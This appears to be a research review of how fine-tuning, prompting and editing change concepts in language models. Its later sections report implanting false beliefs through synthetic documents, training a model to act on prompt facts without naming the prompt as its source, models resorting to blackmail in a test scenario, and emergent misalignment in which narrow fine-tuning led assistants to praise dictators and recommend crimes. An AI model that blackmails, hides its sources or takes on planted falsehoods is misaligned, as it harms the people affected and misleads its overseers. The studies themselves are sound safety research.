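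The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. For each word, they calculated the distance d between the model's eleven ratings and the human ones, then converted it to a similarity score, 1/(1 + d). The average similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.41, which means the typical error fell from roughly 1.6 points per scale to 0.4.

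A model could achieve some of this just by learning how people use the scales, for example that they rate most words near zero for taste. But the correlation between the model's pattern of distances between words and the human pattern also rose, from 0.19 to 0.72. The researchers had standardised each scale first, so a general shift in the ratings would not have been enough to explain this.

Training on Dutch ratings also raised the same correlation for English words to 0.58. The model's ratings of movement improved too, although the Dutch data covered only the six senses.

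Training on multiple-choice questions about perception had almost no effect. The average similarity stayed at 0.16, and on five of the eleven scales the model did no better than before. It mostly rated the same words well as before training (a correlation of 0.66). After training on English ratings, that correlation was close to zero (−0.05).

Wu and colleagues conclude that the training task has to match the property one wants to change. The form of the data is a plausible explanation, because ratings show how strongly people associate a word with a sense, while multiple-choice answers show only which option is correct. But the datasets also differed in size and content. There were 25,938 examples with English ratings and only 800 questions, and the questions were not the same ratings in another format. Converting the ratings into multiple-choice questions would be a cleaner test.

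The researchers also interpret the near-zero correlation as a targeted reorganisation of the model's concepts, in which the worst errors received the largest corrections. A simpler explanation is that if the scores after training are unrelated to the earlier ones, the words that started lowest will gain the most on average. All these measurements use the model's ratings, so training could have changed how it answers rating questions rather than its concepts. Testing whether the rating-trained model also answers perceptual questions better would help distinguish these two possibilities.

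### Training on interchangeable words

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, changed the training objective and then measured the representations themselves. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next word in the text. In "this sticker can be placed here", it treats "attached" as an error, although the sentence would mean much the same. Their method rewards any word in a set T* of interchangeable words:

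L_concept = −log Σ p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to word t, and the sum runs over the words in T*. Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "attached" 0.15 and "put" 0.1. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the concept loss is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. Moving probability from "attached" to "placed" would reduce the ordinary loss but leave the concept loss unchanged.

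The full objective is (1 − λ)L_next-word + λL_concept for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the ordinary loss for everything else. The researchers built each set of substitutes by taking the model's 100 most likely next words and keeping those with a representation similar to the original word's. In a second version, they asked an instruction-tuned model to choose the substitutes.

The researchers trained nine base models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, on about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then averaged the last layer's representations over each sentence and used human ratings from nine datasets to test whether similar sentences were close together. There were four baselines. The first had no further training, and the second had ordinary training on the same text. The third used random sets of words, to check that the content of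 the sets mattered. The fourth had ordinary training on text into which the researchers had substituted the interchangeable words.

| Correlation with human ratings (× 100) | No further training | Ordinary training | Random sets, best setting | Interchangeable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
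| Falcon 3B | 53.9 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 55.9 |

The new objective slightly outperformed all four baselines. Across the nine models, its advantage over ordinary training ranged from 0.45 to 4.3 points and averaged about 1.6. Because the random sets made the representations worse, the benefit can't come just from rewarding several words at once. Giving nouns, verbs and adjectives more weight in ordinary training didn't produce the same improvement. On multiple-choice tests, the new objective helped slightly with factual knowledge and not at all with common sense.

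This is better evidence of an internal change than a model's answers would be, and the controls make the cause of that change clearer. But the method is limited as a way to correct mistaken categories, because the sets come from the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly treats two words as interchangeable, training may strengthen the mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could make concepts too broad or amplify stereotypes.

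The improvement also made no visible difference after a different kind of further training. The researchers trained every version on 50,000 sets of three sentences, pulling sentences with compatible meanings together and pushing contradictory ones apart. This raised all the scores to between about 75 and 82, and the versions of each model ended within 0.9 points of one another. Even a Qwen 1.7B model that had fallen to 18.9 after heavier training on random sets recovered to 79.9. The later training may have erased the earlier changes or overwhelmed them on this test, but either way a developer would have gained nothing measurable by making them first.

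## Redefining familiar words by prompt and by fine-tuning

Training on interchangeable words changes a language model's weights, but a prompt can give a word a new role without changing them. If the prompt contains several solved examples, the model can often apply the pattern to a new case, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples can affect the structure of the model's internal representations as well as its answers, because the representation of each word depends on the text before it. This effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation, which starts again from the pretrained meanings.

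### Familiar words on an arbitrary map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They took a random walk around the grid, moving to a neighbouring square at each step, and listed the words they landed on. They gave this list to the model Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict a word next to the last one on the grid. The prompt didn't mention a grid.

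The researchers averaged each word's representations over the last 50 words of the prompt. They then plotted these averages along the first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions along which the averages varied most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid.

In another experiment, the words formed a ring, and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as expected from their ordinary meanings. By about layer 26, they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

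To measure the fit between representations and map, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average representation of word i, and the sum runs over all pairs of words that are neighbours on the map. (Park and colleagues' main formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every value and changes no comparison.)

Suppose the map is a line with "apple" at one end, "sand" in the middle and "orange" at the other, and each representation is a single number.

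| | Apple | Sand | Orange | Energy | Energy ÷ total for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meanings | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5² + 4² = 41 | 41/42 = 0.98 |
| After a long prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2² + 2² = 8 | 8/24 = 0.33 |

The energy alone can mislead, because it also falls if all the representations shrink towards one point. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides it by the same sum over all pairs, and the last column gives this ratio. For a line of three words, the lowest possible ratio is one third.

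In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

### Shuffled weekdays

Unlike "apple" and "sand", the days of the week have a strong relation that a new map can conflict with, and language models already represent them in a ring. Park and colleagues shuffled the days around a new ring and gave the model pairs of days that were neighbours on it.

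This time the ordinary week still formed a ring in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned the task. Its predictions followed the ordinary week at first, then switched to the new order with more examples.

A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the new ring links each day to the day after next and has a radius of 1, while the old ring has a radius of 2. Across all four components, Monday is about 2.6 from Tuesday and 3.2 from Wednesday. Monday is still closer to Tuesday overall, but the model will answer Wednesday if its later layers use only the new ring. Surface appearance outweighed the lizard's animacy in the same way before the rescaling. The weekday experiment therefore passes a test of answers within the prompt but fails the test of internal structure.

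### Whether the model uses the new geometry

The model might solve the task without a map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a simple copying rule is enough: if B followed A earlier, predict B the next time A appears. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so the rule always gives a valid answer. Language models contain groups of attention heads, called induction circuits, that implement this rule, and disabling them substantially reduced performance.

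Copying could also explain the geometry. One part of an induction circuit adds information about the preceding word to each word's representation. In the three-word example, suppose each word moves halfway towards the average of its neighbours, a step that doesn't require a representation of the whole line. "Apple" moves to 2.5, "sand" to 2.75 and "orange" to 3, which puts them in the right order and lowers the normalised energy from 0.98 to 0.33.

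Park and colleagues had considered a version of this objection. If the model repeated a neighbour as soon as it had seen one, its accuracy on a map of 25 words would reach about 87% after 50 words. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first, then steeply. That counts against perfect copying after one example, but a copying circuit that needs many repetitions could produce a similar curve.

They also tried to move a word on the map by editing its first two principal components to match another word's. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position 61% of the time after the edit, compared with 20% without it. Editing three components raised this to 77%. The geometry evidently has some effect on the answer, as the researchers cautiously conclude, though the edit might work by making the copying circuit look up the wrong word.

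Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the map for anything else. They reproduced the reorganisation in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B. The models usually chose a valid neighbour when the walk was part of their own reply and the next word continued it, but did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in their reply. Yet their representations fitted the map equally well or slightly better in the second case.

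In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it. Accuracy on the 4 by 4 grid was around 40%. Some models passed 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' representations also fitted the map less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert".

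The same paper tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering. They did much better than the smaller models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini made almost no errors when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

Better prompts may help. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked demonstrations helped Qwen3 models with a similar rule if each demonstration included both a walk and matching instructions. But the models sometimes found the answer by elimination, even after the researchers had shuffled the walk in the question. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding completed examples, but these helped little.

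### When "positive" must mean negative

Flipped-label experiments create a more direct conflict. The prompt contains film reviews with swapped labels, so that praise is "negative" and criticism is "positive", and the model has to label a new review the same way.

In the best-known result, Wei and co-authors (2023) found that only very large models could learn to follow flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested the same question on eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using eight classification tasks and up to eight examples per prompt. The paper concludes that such prompts can't override the meaning of a label in models of this size.

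The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that number is worthless as evidence. The paper defines the rate as the probability that an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one. The flip changes every label, in both the two-label and three-label tasks, so no answer can match both. Even a model that had learned the flip perfectly would score zero.

The paper's other figures are more useful. These are for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with eight examples:

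| Dataset | Accuracy with correct examples | Matches true label, flipped examples | Matches flipped label, flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 labels) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB (sentiment, 2 labels) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| SNLI (inference, 3 labels) | 74.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| MNLI (inference, 3 labels) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |

On the sentiment tasks, the model matched the flipped label close to 50% of the time, as it would by guessing, so it neither learned the new meaning nor kept the old one. With no examples, it labeled 90.4% of SST-2 sentences correctly, so about 10% of its answers would have matched the flipped labels. With eight flipped examples, 52.6% matched. On MNLI, by contrast, the model matched the true label almost as often with flipped examples (58.9%) as with none (60.9%).

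An average near 50% could mean that the model guessed on every review, gave them all the same label, or used the flipped labels for some sets of examples but not others. The prompt was also contradictory, because its opening instruction was to classify the review's sentiment as positive or negative, and a model that followed this instruction would get the flipped task wrong.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for results near chance. It tested three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on natural categories, with label words such as "animal" and "food" either in their usual roles or swapped. The examples contributed about 2.7 to 2.9 nats (a unit of log-probability) to the model's preference for one label, and the meaning of the label word contributed about 2.2 to 2.7.

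Suppose the examples contribute 2.8 nats, the label's usual meaning contributes 2.4, and the two simply add. With ordinary labels, the total preference is 5.2 nats, which gives the right label about 99.4% of the two labels' combined probability. With flipped labels, the contributions oppose each other, leaving 0.4 nats, or about 60% for the label that the examples support. The examples still shift the model toward the new rule, but the old meaning nearly cancels their effect. If this is right, a stronger response to the examples could raise that percentage, and there is no fixed barrier to redefining a label.

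### Copying a label without losing the category

Small models can also follow a prompt too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight examples that were all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B was never right when all eight labels were "cat", but it was right 42% of the time when seven were.

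With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four of the models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. These models evidently find it much easier to choose from the labels shown than to swap the meanings of two labels. Repeating a label they were shown may be reasonable, since eight identical labels are decent evidence that the answer is always the same.

The prompt changed which label the models gave without removing their ability to tell dogs from cats. Liu applied the readout of Llama 3.2 1B to its intermediate layers and found that it favoured "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. With balanced labels, the share of cases favouring "dog" also fell, to 49%, so misleading examples can't account for the whole loss. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a balanced prompt restored about 98%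 of the lost probability for "dog".

### Fine-tuning on flipped labels

Fine-tuning can change the weights that give a label its old meaning. Symbol tuning, a method from 2023, trained models on many tasks with arbitrary labels in place of meaningful ones, so the models had to learn each label's role from the prompt. This teaches a model to follow the examples in general, so a developer doesn't have to retrain it for each new definition.

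Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested training on the new definition itself. Their task describes a series of steps and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the correct answer is "No" if they do and "Yes" if they don't. They compared three ways of teaching the flipped version to Gemma-2 27B: putting solved examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on single examples, and fine-tuning on prompts that each contain several solved examples.

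Prompting alone did very poorly. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, especially the combined method. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than the methods that used examples in the prompt, but only because it was close to guessing. Those methods could solve the puzzle but still gave the unflipped answer, which put them below chance. An instruction that all the answers were reversed also helped both fine-tuned versions considerably.

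The researchers permuted the labels in only two tasks, one with yes-or-no answers and one with five shapes. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can change an answer that prompting can't, but weaker evidence that it changes a concept. A model could pass by working out the old answer and swapping "Yes" and "No" at the end, like the wrappers in Jain and colleagues' counting experiments. The researchers didn't test whether "Yes" kept its usual meaning in every other question, as a developer would normally want. If it did, the model would have learned a local exception.

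The effect of model size is also unresolved. The recent flipped-label experiments tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of 2023 had. GPT-5's difficulty with grids is only indirect evidence, because that task requires a model to infer a map and then use it, and doesn't require it to unlearn old positions for the words.

### What the two methods do to representations

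In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same examples in the same order, then examined the model's internals. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". With up to 200 examples per class, Llama 3 8B learned the task about equally well with either method.

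Biases from pretraining were stronger with prompting than with fine-tuning. When prompted, the model tended to generalise as if the rule were "which number is larger?", which pulled its boundary towards the diagonal of the square of possible pairs. It was also sensitive to the order of the examples. When the labels strictly alternated, it continued the alternation regardless of the numbers, so every new pair got the same label. Fine-tuning had biases too, but the pull towards the diagonal was weaker.

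Prompting and fine-tuning differed much more in the representations they produced than in accuracy. After fine-tuning, the representations had collapsed by the middle layers into two opposite directions, one for each label, while after prompting they still reflected the individual number pairs at every layer. The collapse also occurred in Qwen3-8B, and it persisted in Llama when the researchers froze the readout. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the collapse.

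If the same thing happened with animals and plants, fine-tuning would bring the lizard close to the dog, but partly by discarding what distinguishes them. The representation would pass the internal-structure test but be less useful for telling species apart. Confavreux and colleagues predict that the collapse may hinder learning other tasks, though they didn't test this.

The comparison has two limitations. "Baz" and "Rud" had no established meanings to override, so the result applies to redefined words only by analogy. The researchers also measured representations only at the last word of the prompt, just before the model gives its label. Some collapse is likely there, and the model may still have kept the two numbers apart at earlier positions.

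## Moving a thing to a new category in a language model

A model can pass a flipped-label test just by swapping "Yes" and "No" at the end. Category membership allows a stricter test because it supports inferences about other properties. Someone who learns that a korat is a type of cat can infer that it has claws, even if nobody mentions claws. If training has really moved a thing to a new category in a language model, the model should make the same kind of inference.

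Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) built a dataset, *TAXI*, to test edits that move a thing to a new category in a language model. It has 41 categories in six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments), with four members in each category and 183 properties in total. Each edit moves one member to another category in the same group, so a Labrador can become a cow but not a vehicle. The eight animal categories have 32 members, and each member can move to seven other categories, which makes 224 edits. The six groups together have 976 edits.

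### A cobra that should bark

Suppose a model is edited to classify a cobra as a dog. The researchers first check whether the model now assigns "dog" the highest probability among several endings for "A cobra is a type of". Edit success is the share of edits that pass this check.

They then ask the model multiple-choice questions about properties that the edit didn't mention. Dogs bark and snakes don't, so the correct answer to a question about barking should change. Consistency is the model's accuracy on such questions. Dogs and snakes both have backbones, so the answer to a question about backbones should stay the same. Invariance is the model's accuracy on questions about these shared properties.

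An answer counts as correct only if the edited model gives the right option the highest probability. If the right option is "barks" and the model gives "hisses" a probability of 0.5, "barks" 0.3 and two other sounds 0.1 each, its answer is wrong, even if "barks" was near zero before the edit. The wrong options include a property of the old category, so a model unchanged by the edit will usually pick that property and score below chance.

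### Three ways to make the edit

Powell and his co-authors tested three methods on Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the new membership.

The second was ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and co-authors introduced in 2022. It calculates a change to one weight matrix directly. ROME treats the matrix W as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers k (the key) stands for a subject such as "cobra", and the output Wk (the value) carries information about that subject. To attach a new value v* to the cobra's key k*, it replaces W with

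W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, which the editor has chosen so that the model says "dog".

The edit also changes the values of other subjects with similar keys. Suppose C is the identity matrix and the keys are (1, 0) for cobra, (0.8, 0.6) for python and (0, 1) for oak. The python's value then shifts by 80% of the change to the cobra's, while the oak's stays the same. The formula has no term for barking, so the model will predict that a cobra barks only if its later layers derive barking from the new value, as they might for a Labrador.

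The third method changes no weights. It puts the sentence "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before each question.

| | Edit success | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | Not measured | 86% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost always taught the model the new label, but the model then did no better than chance (about 25%) on the properties that should have changed. The unedited model scored lower, at 14%, so fine-tuning may have weakened the old properties without teaching the new ones.

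ROME's successful edits did better than its consistency score suggests, because the score includes the 22% of edits that failed. If consistency was 14% after the failed edits, it must have been about 51% after the successful ones, which is roughly the same as with the prompt and still far from reliable. Ignorance about animals and vehicles is unlikely to be the main reason for the inconsistency, since the unedited model answered 78% of the questions about shared properties correctly.

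The human score comes from 19 people who each answered 100 questions. The researchers told them to imagine the change, much as the prompt told the model to. This makes the human score fair to compare with prompting, but less fair to compare with fine-tuning and ROME. The participants did not come to believe that a cobra is a dog, so their score of 86% measures how well people reason from a supposition. It also shows that the questions have reasonably clear answers.

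Unusual members were slightly easier to move than typical ones, with consistency one to five percentage points higher across the three methods. With ROME, consistency was 45% for unusual members, such as the Pekingese among dogs, and 40% for typical ones, such as the Labrador. The names of typical members appear about ten times as often in a large collection of web text, and one would expect a category with more support in the pretraining data to be harder to override.

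There seem to be no published results of this kind for models released in 2025 or 2026. Later research on editing has used other tests. *UniEdit* (2025) compares ten earlier benchmarks, and TAXI isn't one of them. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) edits newer models, including Qwen3-14B, but tests them on datasets of individual facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes methods that check whether an edit is consistent with a hierarchy of concepts, and notes that benchmarks built on logical rules are laborious to write and hard to scale. Newer models may well do better than Llama-2 7B, particularly when the change is in the prompt.

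The TAXI scores are also based only on the model's answers. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) studies how models pass properties from a category to its members, but it does not establish how an edit affects the internal directions involved.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

A TAXI edit gives the model one short statement, whereas pretraining presents most facts in many different contexts. Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to imitate this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Their procedure had four steps:

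1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, propose specific documents of each type, write them, and then criticise and revise them.
3. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
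4. Fine-tune the assistant to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining, but without training it to produce the tag.

The tag and the web pages are there to limit the model's tendency to bring up the implanted fact when it isn't relevant. The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

The researchers compared this with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method that also treats a weight matrix as a table of keys and values. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the imaginary world into single-sentence edits, which is a harder task than the method is designed for. Short edits lost the context that connected them, while longer ones gave less precise keys.

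### How deep the change goes

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the false fact mattered but the question didn't mention it. For example, a model might have to write code to control a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, or roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents usually used the false fact unless it was very implausible, while AlphaEdit did poorly.

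The researchers challenged models from the two more successful methods, prompting and training on documents. They told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

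Another prompt told the model to pretend that the false fact was true. It worked well on direct questions but poorly when the researchers also told the model to scrutinise its reasoning. TAXI's "Imagine that" prompt might fail in the same way, but TAXI never challenges the model's answers, so it can't show whether this happens.

To test internal representations, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted facts. After either prompting or training on documents, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. But the prompted models often abandoned the same facts when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change.

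A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained each probe on all but one of these facts, plus 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and tested it on the one left out. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. But they may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style rather than disbelief, since those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

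The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was beforehand.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Stricter probe identified it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before they end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
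| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Across 24 false facts, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures of success. A model trained on an egregious false fact could also accept it in one task and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' conjecture that a network may store one concept in disconnected pieces.

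"A cobra is a dog" is at the egregious end of this scale, so synthetic documents might work least well on the edits that TAXI tests. Correcting a real mistake should be easier. If a model wrongly treats a lizard as a plant, documents that describe lizards as animals will agree with most of what it learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues tested neither case.

Their tests of generality also aren't pure tests of inheritance, because the documents describe many consequences of the fact. To test inheritance, a researcher would have to write thousands of documents that treat cobras as dogs, remove every reference to barking, and then ask the model what sound a cobra makes.

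The variety of the documents may explain why this training generalised better than fine-tuning did in TAXI. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. More varied documents may also state more of the consequences outright, so the improvement could come partly from wider coverage rather than better inference.

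### Teaching a model to accept facts from its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. Their approach resembles symbol tuning, but for facts instead of the meanings of labels.

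The researchers generated false facts and wrote documents that assumed each one was true. They trained the model to predict each document when its fact came first, in the special field. They then used the same field for facts the model hadn't trained on, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. If the model treats this as true, it should give a high altitude when asked how far above sea level Canada's capital is.

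Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on a fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The starting score is low partly because a response counted only if it didn't mention the prompt. On another set of 80 facts, the original model followed the fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, belief rates rose in the same way but were lower.

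On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model nearly matched models trained on documents about the specific fact, except on events after its training data ended. It was more likely to back down when a user said reliable sources disagreed.

The researchers translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced many of these terms, but in the trained model it produced no more of them than a true fact did. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's answers.

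The researchers then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate on some tests, but the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to say where it got the fact.

### Other things that move by accident

Implanting a fact can also disturb categories that the researcher didn't mean to change. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training models on synthetic documents about invented companies and people made them more likely to treat other invented things as real. They measured this "reality drift" by giving models unfinished text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The average probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being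 real rose from 1% to 55%.

This happened when they trained a model that was already post-trained. They got better results from a method they call grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the post-trained model's weights. The next table shows the results for five false claims. For a fair comparison, the ordinary method's row comes from an earlier point in training, when belief in the claims was close to the grafted model's. The last column is the gap between the average probability that real things are real and the average probability that made-up things are real.

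| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Gap between real and made-up things |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 87.3 |
| Documents after post-training | 84.2 | 60.3 |
| Grafted change | 81.8 | 80.5 |

With a similar level of belief in the claims, the grafted model kept a much clearer boundary between real and made-up things. The timing of the training seems to matter more than the content of the documents. In the OLMo-3 32B family, only a change trained before any post-training avoided most of the damage, while changes trained at each of three later stages reduced the gap considerably. However, the grafted change had a weaker effect on the behaviour the researchers wanted to produce.

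### Whether earlier changes last longer

Grafting only approximates a change to the pretraining data. Nutter and colleagues also made the change directly, by giving a base model the documents during continued pretraining and then post-training it. This model accepted the invented things in the documents as readily as a model that received the documents at the end. Its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than in a comparison model that never saw the documents, a smaller side effect than training at the end produced. But it showed less of the intended concern for animal welfare, scoring 46 out of 100, compared with 66 for the model trained at the end and 29 for the comparison model.

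*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that earlier learning lasts longer. The researchers gave small language models a fixed amount of text about music, divided it between pretraining and post-training in different proportions, and then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Before the chemistry fine-tuning, the models that saw all the music text in post-training predicted music text best. Afterward, models that had seen some of it in pretraining predicted it better. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text and did not test whether they kept a category.

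Early exposure may also reduce damage to other knowledge. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) mixed specialised text into pretraining and then fine-tuned on the same text. These models forgot less general knowledge than models that first saw the specialised text in fine-tuning, apparently because they had less left to learn. They also saw the specialised text many more times in total, so timing was not the only difference.

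A change introduced later in pretraining can be more robust than one introduced at the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights, adding refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text to the data from the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary text generation, the models with later starts often resisted harmful requests best. But an earlier start made it easier for a linear probe to separate safe text from harmful text, so a sharper internal boundary didn't guarantee better behaviour.

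Later training can also undo much of an early change. Nutter and colleagues tested a 120-billion-weight model that Cho and co-authors had trained on documents about good conduct before post-training. Before post-training, the model never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario that allowed it, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After the first stage of post-training, the rates were 31.5% and 37%. Grafting the same early change onto the comparison model at that point lowered its rate to 1.2%, but the grafted change hadn't been through any post-training.

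Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how little contrary data it can take to reverse a model's trained behaviour. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

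This design also has two competing features, and the documents determined the outcome only when the fine-tuning examples did not settle it. The amounts of data aren't directly comparable, though, because the fine-tuning examples had the same form as the test and most of the documents didn't. The model that had switched to profit could still describe the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making money about as often as those of the model that hadn't switched. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' models kept the ability to count one letter after fine-tuning taught them to count another.

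## When narrow fine-tuning teaches a broader category

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on thousands of medical questions, each paired with harmful advice. The rules "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly" both fit every example. The data contain nothing that would rule out the broader rule, such as a sensible answer to a question about money, so the model's inductive bias determines which rule it learns. Many models learn the broader one, at least in part.

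### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers meant to prevent, such as lying or giving dangerous advice. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

Betley and co-authors discovered in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can teach a model a broader category. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This behavior largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code didn't cause it.

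In most of these experiments, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and co-authors found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed beforehand.

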